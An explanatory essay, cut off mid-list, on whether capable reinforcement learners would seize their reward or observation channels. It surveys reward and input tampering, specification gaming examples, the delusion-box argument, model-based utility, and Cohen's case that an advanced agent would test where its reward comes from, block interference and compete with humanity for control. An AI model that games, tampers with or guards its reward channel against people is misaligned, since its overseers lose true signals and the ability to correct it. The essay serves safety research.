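# Would capable reinforcement learners seize control of their reward or observation channels?

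## What is a reward channel, and what counts as seizing it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, that is meant to measure how well it did, rather than by being shown the right action. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. The designers want some task done in the world, but the system receives only the number. Something physical has to produce and deliver that number (a sensor, a program, a person at a keyboard), so a capable enough system could in principle raise its reward by interfering with whatever produces or delivers it instead of doing the task. Researchers have argued for well over a decade about whether a capable learner would do that.

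*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used a cleaning robot to illustrate a range of possible accidents, and this section uses a variant of that example. A camera on the ceiling watches an office floor. A program on a nearby computer counts the messes in each picture and sends the robot a reward of 1 if the count is zero and 0 otherwise. The robot steers using its own camera. The office manager wrote the scoring rule and can revise it.

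At each time step the robot receives an observation (the picture from its own camera), takes an action (drive forward, lower the mop) and receives a reward. The world has changed a little by then, and the cycle repeats. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. Learning means finding a policy that brings in a lot of reward over time, and "over time" needs a definition. The usual one, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, is the discounted sum

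G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Since the robot cannot know the future, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of G.

The discount factor, γ, sets the planning horizon, meaning how far into the future reward still counts. With γ at 0, only the next reward matters. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. The horizon can determine whether interference yields more discounted reward than the intended task. Suppose people keep spilling things, so a robot that only cleans earns an average of 0.5 per step. It could instead spend 15 steps covering the ceiling camera, earning nothing meanwhile, and then earn 1 per step forever because the program finds no messes in a black picture. Covering the camera gives the larger discounted sum whenever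 γ¹⁵ exceeds 0.5, which it does at γ = 0.99 (0.86) but not at γ = 0.95 (0.46).

### Two kinds of learner

There is more than one way to find a good policy, and two of them matter for the argument. A model-based learner first learns how the world responds to its actions and what reward follows. It then searches through possible courses of action for the one with the highest predicted return. A policy-gradient learner needs no such model. It tries things out, and after each batch of attempts the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions which preceded high reward become more likely. (A third family learns estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and acts on those.)

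The two learners would come to block the ceiling camera in different ways. The planner needs only an accurate model. If the model predicts that a covered lens yields a reward of 1, the planner's search will find that plan even though the robot has never touched the camera. Policy-gradient training doesn't push the robot towards the camera until some attempt happens to block it. The update then strengthens whatever the robot did, whether or not the network represents cameras, programs or rewards.

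The likelihood of such an accident depends partly on how much each of the robot's actions does. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab*, a report on a simulation platform for studying tampering, that a system choosing among high-level actions may need very few steps to produce behaviour that looks complex. A robot that picks motor currents will hardly ever cover a ceiling camera by chance, but one that picks instructions such as "hang the dust sheet from the ceiling" might do it in one step.

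*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, 2019) argues that both kinds of learner can have an incentive to interfere, provided the trained system can predict the results of interfering. A good planner can do this by construction, but it is a guess that a policy-gradient network has learned to. The two kinds also overlap, since policy-gradient training can produce a network that does some planning of its own.

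### The parts of the channel

The standard formalism of reinforcement learning excludes this problem by treating the reward as a fact about the environment that reaches the learner intact. Kumar and colleagues call this assumption secure feedback. It is true in many simulations, because nothing in the simulated world corresponds to the score, but false in a physical setting such as an office. Amodei and colleagues point out that even a reward as abstract as the score of a board game has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors.

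The reward channel is everything, physical or computational, between the state of the world and the number the learner receives. The observation channel is everything between the world and the data the learner perceives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first circulated in 2019, take the reward channel apart in a way that fits the robot well. Simplified, their model is

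r = R(O(s))

where s is the state of the office, O is the process that turns the office into a picture, and R is the scoring program. Mopping the floor raises r by changing s, which is what the manager had in mind. But O and R are also parts of the world, and the robot's actions may reach them.

The robot might get into the office computer and edit the program R, or overwrite its output. The paper calls this reward function tampering. It cites a real bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves in the game, which a capable agent could in principle use to set the score. Under the paper's definition, an agent tampers when its influence on the program breaks one of the conditions under which the designer expects the program to match the intended task, for instance that nobody alters the source code.

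The definition also covers the manager, who decides what future versions of the program will be. Suppose the first version has a bug that gives full marks for any wet floor, even a dirty one. A robot that avoided the manager so that nobody would notice and fix the bug would be tampering in this sense, even though it had touched no code. A robot that persuaded the manager to adopt a laxer rule would also be tampering. Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about channels that include a human, because an agent whose reward depends on a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

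The robot could also interfere with O, the feed from the ceiling camera, by covering the lens or taping a photograph of a spotless floor in front of it. The program would run exactly as written, but on false input. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, which means the agent changes how the picture relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, beyond the range of variation the designer allowed for.

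The robot could also tamper with its own observations. In this office they don't affect the score, so it would gain nothing by blinding itself. But many designs compute the reward from what the agent itself observes. The robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it can collect the reward by closing its eyes. In such designs the reward and observation channels coincide. The limiting case is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. When the robot and the scoring program share a camera, the robot has a reason not to tamper with it, because a blinded robot can no longer find its way around. If they use separate cameras, the robot can cover the one on the ceiling and still see.

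### Tampering and gaming

Tampering is changing a reward or observation channel so that its output no longer tracks what it was built to measure. Older papers often call this "wireheading". Reward gaming, which is more familiar, is earning high reward through unintended behaviour while the channel works as built. Suppose the manager changes the rule and gives the robot one point for every mess it removes. The robot could then tip over the waste bins and clean up after itself all day. The camera would record each removal and the program would count it correctly, but the manager chose the wrong thing to count.

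Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 real examples of gaming by the time they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled through the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

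*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A simplified score, or proxy, gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms together, when the true values are 1 and 2. The proxy therefore ranks the worse outcome first, even though no sensor has failed. In this example, a proxy can be exploited in this way exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

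The literature has not always distinguished seizing the reward channel from other causes of misleading reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) deliberately groups them together. It distinguishes the true reward of a state from the observed reward, and defines a corruption function that maps one to the other in each state. In this framework, the circling boat, a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel are all in states with high observed reward and low true reward. The cause of the mismatch made no difference to what the paper set out to prove about how badly a learner can do when it cannot trust its rewards.

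In a 2021 paper, Everitt and a partly different group of co-authors narrowed the subject to inappropriate influence on the reward process and explicitly excluded gaming. But they also call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", because it fools the scoring program without altering it. The boundary between tampering and gaming is clearest when an agent changes the program and least clear when it interferes with the camera.

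One real experiment is hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object and was rewarded according to human judgements of its behaviour. Instead, it held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grip to the people judging the video. The camera accurately showed what was in front of it, and Krakovna and colleagues classify the case as gaming. But under the 2021 paper's test, holding a picture in front of a lens can count as tampering, because the test depends on how the image relates to the task (whether the object is in the hand), not to the scene as a whole.

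The cleaning robot could do the same by parking between the ceiling camera and a coffee stain. A designer would accept the robot passing under the camera, as it must while mopping, but not parking there. Somewhere between the two, the robot leaves the "intended range", which is defined only in the designer's mind. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They can measure how much the reward the agent reads differs from the one its supervisor sent, and they advise comparing both this difference and performance on the real task against a baseline agent.

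### The link to Goodhart's law

The distinction is useful despite its vague boundary because the two failures call for different repairs. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a designer might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, since a robot that uses more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more, and the robot might then pour the bottle down the drain. Bleach use was only loosely linked to cleanliness from the start, so the robot could score well without cleaning. A designer can respond by tightening the measure, which for the Lego arm means also requiring that the red block be the right way up and line up with the blue one.

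Tampering can corrupt a measurement that was perfectly accurate before. The ceiling camera could have caught every crumb for a year and would still report a clean floor once something covered the lens. A better definition of cleanliness wouldn't help, because the black picture lacks the evidence needed to apply it. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an economy for a reward built from economic indicators. Even if the indicators captured exactly what people want, the AI could still manipulate the surveys that produce them. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) gives a reason to expect attacks on the measuring device, which is that the device is usually much smaller than the thing it measures. The camera's lens, for example, is easier to control than a whole office floor.

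That leaves two kinds of defence. One is to put the channel out of the agent's reach, as simulators do, though Everitt and colleagues doubt that walls and encryption will stop increasingly capable agents. The other is to build agents with no incentive to tamper with the channel. Designs with this aim include value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter describe in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and "current-RF optimization", which Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

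### Two questions

Whether anyone needs such defences depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a reward maximiser would do, meaning an agent that by definition chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Analysis alone can answer much of this question. Everitt and colleagues count any agent that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement-learning agent, and they say it has an instrumental goal to cause an outcome if it can do so and this would increase its observed reward. By that standard, an agent that could increase its observed reward by tampering with the ceiling camera would have an instrumental goal to do so.

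The second question is whether training with reward produces a reward maximiser. Definitions can't settle this, and the 2021 paper doesn't address it because it covers only the objective that the designers set. The answer depends on what the network learns, and researchers have begun to test language models for reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about what will earn reward. If the robot learned its job in an office where the camera was always out of reach, it may have learned to choose actions by the reward it predicts, or to mop wherever it sees dirt. Its training scores could be the same either way, and the difference would show only once it could reach the camera, for example because somebody left a ladder under it.

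## Why would an ideal reward maximiser fake its own observations?

Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that an ideal reward maximiser able to rewrite its own observations would make them show the highest possible reward, whatever was happening in the world. The argument takes only a few lines of algebra and concerns an agent defined mathematically, not a trained one.

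### The ideal agent

Ring and Orseau adapted AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly rational reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* presents AIXI, which has to learn and act at the same time, as a combination of two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows the probabilities. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction, describes how to learn the probabilities, but only for an observer that cannot influence what it predicts.

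AIXI treats every computer program that could have produced its observations so far as a hypothesis about the world. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards any program whose output contradicts its observations. To choose an action, it looks ahead through all the ways it could act, averages the future reward over the remaining programs, and takes the action with the highest average. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the full definition in one line of algebra.

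No computer can run AIXI exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Ring and Orseau note that only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes such an agent useful for studying the limits of computable ones. If it fakes its observations, the cause cannot be poor planning.

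Their general agent has three main parts. The utility function u gives a number between 0 and 1 to any history h, meaning the record of all actions and observations so far. The horizon function w sets how much utility at each future step counts now. The prior ρ assigns a probability to every computable environment before the agent has seen anything, and AIXI's weighting by program length is one possible prior. The agent then computes

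v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The first line defines the value of taking action a after history h as the average value over all the observations o that might follow. The second defines the value of a history as its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. Different choices of u and w produce different agents, and Ring and Orseau compare four.

### The box and the threshold

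The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. The inner environment sends out an observation oₑ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

o = d(oₑ)

The agent writes d. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action that goes to the inner environment. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The cleaning robot, for example, might have a single camera, which also determines its score, and a small screen it can hold in front of the lens. The ordinary part of its action moves the mop, and the other part sets what the screen shows.

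The first of the four agents is the reinforcement learner. Each of its observations contains a reward between 0 and 1 along with other information, and its utility is the latest reward. Its horizon function counts the next m steps equally and ignores everything after them. To maximise its utility, it needs only a short program for the box that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged.

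But the agent may not be sure that there is a box. Let P(DB) be its credence that one exists, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Measuring value as average reward per step, Ring and Orseau compare two bounds:

value of using the box ≥ P(DB) · 1

value of not using it ≤ P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The first bound assumes that an attempt to use a box that isn't there earns nothing at all. The second assumes that if there is no box, ordinary behaviour earns the maximum. Both assumptions are as unfavourable to the box as they could be. Even so, the first value exceeds the second once P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1, so the agent uses the box at the latest when

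P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent earns nothing without the box (r = 0), the threshold is 0.5. At r = 0.5, the reward the cleaning robot earned when people kept spilling things, the threshold rises to 0.67. At r = 0.9, it is 0.91.

Using the box is a bet that it exists. If it does, the agent gains 1 − r per step. If it doesn't, the agent loses up to 1. With r = 0, the possible gain and loss are equal, so even odds are enough. With r = 0.9, the agent can gain only 0.1, so it needs odds of ten to one that the box exists. An agent that already earns high reward from the task therefore needs stronger evidence before it switches. But the required probability reaches 1 only when r = 1, so any agent with less than perfect reward will switch once it is sure enough. A designer can delay the switch by making the task easier or increasing its reward, but cannot rule it out this way.

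The formula also overstates how much evidence the agent needs. Suppose that honest work gets reward r whether or not there is a box, and that a failed attempt to use one still gets nothing. The condition is then P(DB) > r, with thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. This barely changes the threshold for an agent that already gets high reward, but an agent that gets none would try the box if it thought there was any chance the box existed.

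Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this argument works for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so it does not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs. It does require an agent that maximises expected utility and a utility that the box can fake.

### Agents without a reward signal

The problem can arise without a reward signal. The second agent, the goal-seeker, gets a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal and 0 at all other times, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It tests for success using only its observations. Suppose it needs f steps to feed itself the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test, and n steps to achieve the goal without the box. Faking is then worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻ᶠ and doing the real task at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the agent will use the box if P(DB) exceeds 2ᶠ⁻ⁿ. If faking takes 3 steps and the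 real task takes 10, this threshold is below 1 per cent.

That figure isn't comparable with the reinforcement learner's threshold, though it looks far lower, because the two rest on different assumptions. Ring and Orseau assumed that a world without a box would give the reinforcement learner the maximum reward, but that honest work would take the goal-seeker n steps in either kind of world.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Ring and Orseau rely on a known result that an ideal predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it settles on the true environment q, where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. The more probable the environment was at the outset, the fewer errors the predictor makes. The environments that contain a delusion box are together more probable than the single one the agent is in. In a made-up example,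 if the prior probability of some box existing is 2⁻¹⁰ and that of this exact office is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent needs about 10 errors to become convinced of the box and about 1,000 to understand the office. It therefore learns about the box first, and can then have the box display a blank picture forever and never make another mistake.

Both of these agents lose information about the world because they have to replace the observations it sends them. The reinforcement learner can alter its reward and still read everything else. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its capacity to reason and take in information. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the box to the experiments behind the word "wireheading", in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard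 considers the analogy exact only for reinforcement learners, because the other agents have no reward signal.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it prefers histories that were improbable beforehand, and its horizon function counts only a single moment m steps ahead. It does best if, by then, its observations have ruled out as many environments as possible. Observations of the inner environment can rule out environments that contain a box, but faked observations can't, because all of those environments are consistent with whatever the agent programs the box to display. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent "will not consistently use" the box, which leaves room for occasional use, and they suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

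That recommendation has not held up well. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the result holds if programs in the box cannot generate random observations. If they could, the agent could supply itself with an endless stream of improbable data. Randomness in the world causes similar trouble. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that agents which seek high-entropy observations, as this one does, get distracted by noise. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a software demonstration of small, computable relatives of AIXI. In a simulated maze with a source of random signals beside the starting square, two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third agent, designed to maximise the expected change in its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally, because it could learn nothing from random signals.

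A better measure of knowledge fixes that fault, but a robot that seeks only knowledge has no reason to mop the floor unless it might learn something by doing so. Hibbard objects that such an agent's utility function is too specialised for most of what people would want an agent to do, and that the agent could still take harmful actions as a means to its goal.

### Would the agent find the box, and could it afford to use it?

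Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. This matters little for the reinforcement learner, because the algebra is simple. The assumptions matter more. One of them, which appears only in a footnote, is that the agent has explored enough to make P(DB) as high as the argument requires. It has to explore because it doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, one of which programs the delusion box.

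Even an ideal agent might not explore that much. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. It therefore never departs from the policy and never learns that it was wrong. In a small example from *AIXIjs*, the agent starts out believing that the neighbouring squares are probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever, whereas waiting in the corner loses it only 1. It stays in the corner for the whole simulation, although the maze contains no traps.

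That agent would never discover a delusion box on the other side of the room, or the job it was meant to do there. A designer who wants a robot to learn its way around an office has to let it explore, and while learning where the mop is, it may also learn how its camera works. The agent doesn't have to stumble on the box either, because any relevant evidence, including a wiring diagram, can raise P(DB).

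The same software has a demonstration in which the box is easy to find. One square of the maze lets the agent overwrite its reward signal with the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶, while the ordinary source of reward gives 100. *AIXIjs* describes using this square as "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser. The demonstration illustrates the argument but hardly tests it, since the faked reward is about a hundred trillion times the real one. In Ring and Orseau's model, by contrast, faking can at most raise the reward from r to 1.

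AIXI's inventor, Hutter, raised a different doubt in 2012, when he considered what a robot controlled by AIXI might do if released into society. He asked whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system, and answered "Likely no", because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small. He also referred readers to Ring and Orseau, however.

In Ring and Orseau's first model, the agent cannot die. AIXI has the same assumption built in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", meaning that it takes itself to act on the world from outside, where nothing that happens can overwrite its policy. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that their agents have nothing to lose by using the delusion box. When they dropped the assumption and let the environment alter the agent's code, the reinforcement learner under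 certain conditions acted like an agent whose only task is to survive.

Hutter's objection seems to depend on the comparison with drugs, which ruin people partly by making them stop looking after themselves. A reinforcement learner that falsifies only its reward can still see its battery level, and if it plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to keep the battery charged. Faking would be fatal to an agent that had to give up its real observations to do it, or to one that discounted the future so steeply that it ignored next week's flat battery.

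### Utility over a learned model

The argument rests mainly on the assumption that utility depends only on observations. An agent with such a utility function is indifferent between a clean floor and a perfect picture of one, and will take whichever is easier to get. An obvious repair is to let utility depend on the whole history of actions and observations, not just the latest reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) developed a rigorous version of AIXI that does this and proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. But a history is still only a record of what the agent did and what reached its sensors. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to an earlier proposal of this type for that reason.

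A utility function over histories could give a low score to any history in which the agent programs the box, but only if the designer knew in advance which actions do that. In an unfamiliar environment nobody knows this, so the agent has to work out for itself which actions change the world and which change only its observations.

Hibbard proposed to make use of that knowledge. The agent first infers from its history the most probable model of the environment, call it q. It then calculates utility from the internal state of the model:

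u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, such as whether the floor was dirty at each moment, and the sum weights each history by its probability. If the robot considers holding a screen in front of its lens, the model predicts that the camera will show a clean floor while the real floor stays dirty. The utility function takes the state of the real floor as its input, so the plan scores badly.

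Hibbard draws a comparison with someone whose two dogs are asleep in the next room. The owner cares how the dogs are and, when they are out of sight, relies on a mental model to judge this. A film on television doesn't affect that judgement, because the owner knows it is make-believe.

In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, the world contains a variable that is true or false. It takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess on the previous step matches the variable. It can observe the variable or override its own display to see whatever it likes. If the agent overrides the display for a step or two and then stops, the old value reappears, so the agent can infer that something other than the display was storing that value.

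An agent that keeps watching knows the next value three times out of four and otherwise has an even chance of guessing it, for an average score of 0.875. If it overrides the display permanently, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the display alone. If its guess were scored against the display instead of the variable, it could set the display to match its guess every time and score a perfect 1. The world and the delusion box are the same in both cases, so whether the agent uses the box depends on what its utility refers to.

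In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly and must infer from two others. It gets this right 99 per cent of the time if it watches, and half the time if it doesn't. In both examples, the agent has a model-based utility function, so it needs accurate estimates of the world to act well, and it can't keep them accurate without undistorted observations. But once an agent has learned a fully deterministic world, watching adds nothing, and the agent has no particular reason to protect its senses, though no reason to tamper with them either. Hibbard answers that the physical universe isn't deterministic.

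Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove a general result. The method also requires the designer to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. Hibbard suggests starting with specifications, such as a description or a set of pictures, and having the agent find the part of its model that matches them. To reward an agent for the health of a person named John Smith, for example, the designer would have to specify John Smith and health well enough for the agent to recognise both. But a specification may match nothing in the model, or several things.

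The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. He means this as a defence, since an agent with so poor a model would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is fair for gross errors, but subtler ones are more worrying because the utility function now inherits them. If the robot's model treats a floor under a rug as clean, the robot can raise its utility by buying rugs, and it has no separate reward signal to correct the error.

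A designer would therefore want the agent to keep improving its model, and its utility function with it. But Hibbard also saw that the agent, which chooses its actions by its current utility function, may calculate that the best way to maximise that function is to prevent the next update. And the designer has lost the main convenience of reward, which is that an office manager can score how clean a floor is without defining "clean".

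## Can rewards teach an agent that the reward is not the goal?

A designer who wants to score floors without defining "clean" needs the agent to work out what the scores stand for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that rewards cannot teach an advanced agent this. Suppose people send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

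Ring and Orseau calculated how confident an agent would have to be that a delusion box existed before it used one, but said little about how it would become that confident. Cohen and colleagues try to explain how this could happen. Their agent starts with no special interest in cameras or wires, but during its ordinary work it comes to suspect that its reward depends on them.

### A perfect measure, seen through a camera

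The argument starts with a device that designers could never have in practice. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the paper's lead author, describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is always an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a character-recognition program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has no ready-made model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

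Such a box rules out a faulty measure as the cause of a bad outcome. Cohen dislikes calling the failure he has in mind "specification gaming" because the term implies that the designer could have avoided it by thinking harder.

To replace the camera with a typed instruction such as "make the world better," designers would need a way to turn that text into a program that selects actions as the text intends. Cohen has seen no convincing way to do this, though he doesn't call it impossible. Today's language models do follow written instructions, but they learned to do so partly through reward, so we still have to ask what the rewards taught them.

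After a while the agent has a record of its actions, observations and rewards, and it needs a hypothesis that explains the rewards. Two of them fit the record perfectly:

- The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" here means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means near it. For the cleaning robot, the distal hypothesis is that it earns a reward of 1 when the floor is clean, and the proximal hypothesis is that it earns 1 when the ceiling camera's picture shows no mess. Other hypotheses are even more proximal, such as that the reward equals the number the recognition program sends down the wire.

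More experience of the ordinary kind doesn't help the agent choose. A rational agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which for the distal hypothesis D and the proximal hypothesis P comes to

odds of D over P after the data = odds before × Pr(data | D) / Pr(data | P)

As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same however many correct rewards the agent receives. The designers can't fix this by giving rewards more carefully, because the rewards are already correct.

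### What a sheet of paper teaches

The agent can settle this by making the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. For example, it could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4.

| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal hypothesis predicts | Proximal hypothesis predicts | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
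| The world improves | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent receives a reward of 1 because the recognition program handles the false number exactly as it would a real one. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent then remembers a reward that matched the camera but not the box, so it can no longer believe that rewards always match the box.

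An agent that allows for glitches may need more than one trial. Suppose it thinks that, if the distal hypothesis is true, any given trial has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a stray 1. Each trial that gives a 1 then divides the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 1,000, so three such trials bring odds of a billion to one down to even. The agent might also get this evidence without running a trial, for example if a leaf stuck to the lens and the reward changed while the box did not.

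No experiment can show the agent that reward doesn't depend on the signal delivering it, because the agent would have to receive a reward that the signal didn't deliver. It could tamper with the wire behind the camera and find that the camera hypothesis was false too, but that would only lead it to think that reward depends on something even nearer to itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) make the same point about AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. One of AIXI's many hypotheses is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer, and since this is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it.

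A person who held up the sheet of paper would be more likely to say that the camera had misread the box. An agent could likewise hypothesize that reward tracks the box except when something blocks the view. This hypothesis fits the third row of the table as well as the proximal hypothesis does. But both predict that paper in front of the camera yields a reward of 1, so an agent that chooses actions by the reward it expects will use the paper under either hypothesis. Believing that the reading was false would matter only to an agent that already cared about the box, and the designers were counting on the rewards to make it care.

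Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, it acts to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as it counts reward. A sheet of paper with a 1 on it works only until somebody takes it down, so the best plan also has to stop people from interfering. According to the argument, this brings the agent into competition with humanity for resources.

### Labelling the false rewards

An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that designers put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen asked how the designers would tell it. If they press a button that marks the current reward as false, the distal hypothesis stays the same, but the proximal hypothesis becomes "the reward equals the number the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button", which again fits everything the agent has observed. The correction reaches the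 agent through another physical channel, which the agent might also control.

The manoeuvre does make the proximal hypothesis more complicated. If the agent prefers simple explanations, enough such corrections might make that hypothesis too unlikely to be worth testing. Cohen said he would like people to find out whether approaches like this are reasonable. This is the most promising of the approaches that use only rewards to teach the agent, though it would work by making the agent disregard the true explanation of its rewards.

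### Demonstrations, comparisons and other evidence

Designers can also inform an agent about its goal without rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that. But it sees their actions only through a machine's recordings. The distal hypothesis is that people chose their actions to bring about good things. The proximal hypothesis is that they chose them so that the machine would record human-like actions, which it did every time the agent saw them act. An agent that accepted the proximal hypothesis would take over the machine to make sure it kept recording such actions.

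Cohen thinks this agent has a similar incentive to test the two hypotheses, though the test would look different. He concedes that the agent may find the proximal hypothesis implausible from the outset. That seems right if the demonstrator is someone filmed chopping onions at home, but it is less clear if the demonstrator was hired and is chopping the onions so that a machine will record it. According to the summary of the 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues find an analogous failure in approximate solutions to "assistance games", a related formalism in which an agent tries to help a person whose goal it has to infer.

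Comparisons, in which a person tells the agent that one action is better than another, raise a different problem. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a 2022 essay for a prize competition on the risks of AI, Cohen treats them as a version of telling the agent the long-run value of each action. Nobody could do this accurately for the agent's most inventive plans, since it would take a better model of the world than the designers have. People can only give their opinion of which action looks more promising.

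An agent trained on such opinions should behave much like an imitator of a person told to weigh each action before taking it. Cohen regards imitation as fairly safe, and he expects this agent to be no safer and no more capable than an imitator. On that view, using comparisons this way avoids the danger only by giving up plans that people can't evaluate. Developers often use comparisons differently, as OpenAI did in 2017, to train a model that then scores a reinforcement learner. That score is a reward, so it brings back the original ambiguity.

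A more ambitious proposal is to have people rate hypothetical histories of actions and observations as well as real ones. But in some histories, the agent could covertly start other programs that seize control and keep its observations looking normal. A person reading such a history would see nothing wrong and rate it highly. The agent would learn that a state of the world is as good as it seems to someone who sees only the agent's actions and observations.

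Labels for true and false statements have the same weakness. An agent could take "true" to mean that the statement is true, that a person would judge it to be true, or that somebody presses the right buttons on the right keyboard. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the data will contradict only the first meaning.

Cohen concludes that the kind of information an agent gets about its goal matters less than the agent's ignorance of the world. An agent that has to learn how the world works must consider many explanations of the evidence about its goal, and some will refer to the machinery that delivers that evidence. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore attributes the incentive to deceive people and resist their control to long-term planning agents in general, not only to those that learn from reward.

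### Six assumptions

The argument needs an agent that thinks of the proximal hypothesis, bothers to test it, and can profit from the result. Cohen's essay sets out six assumptions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
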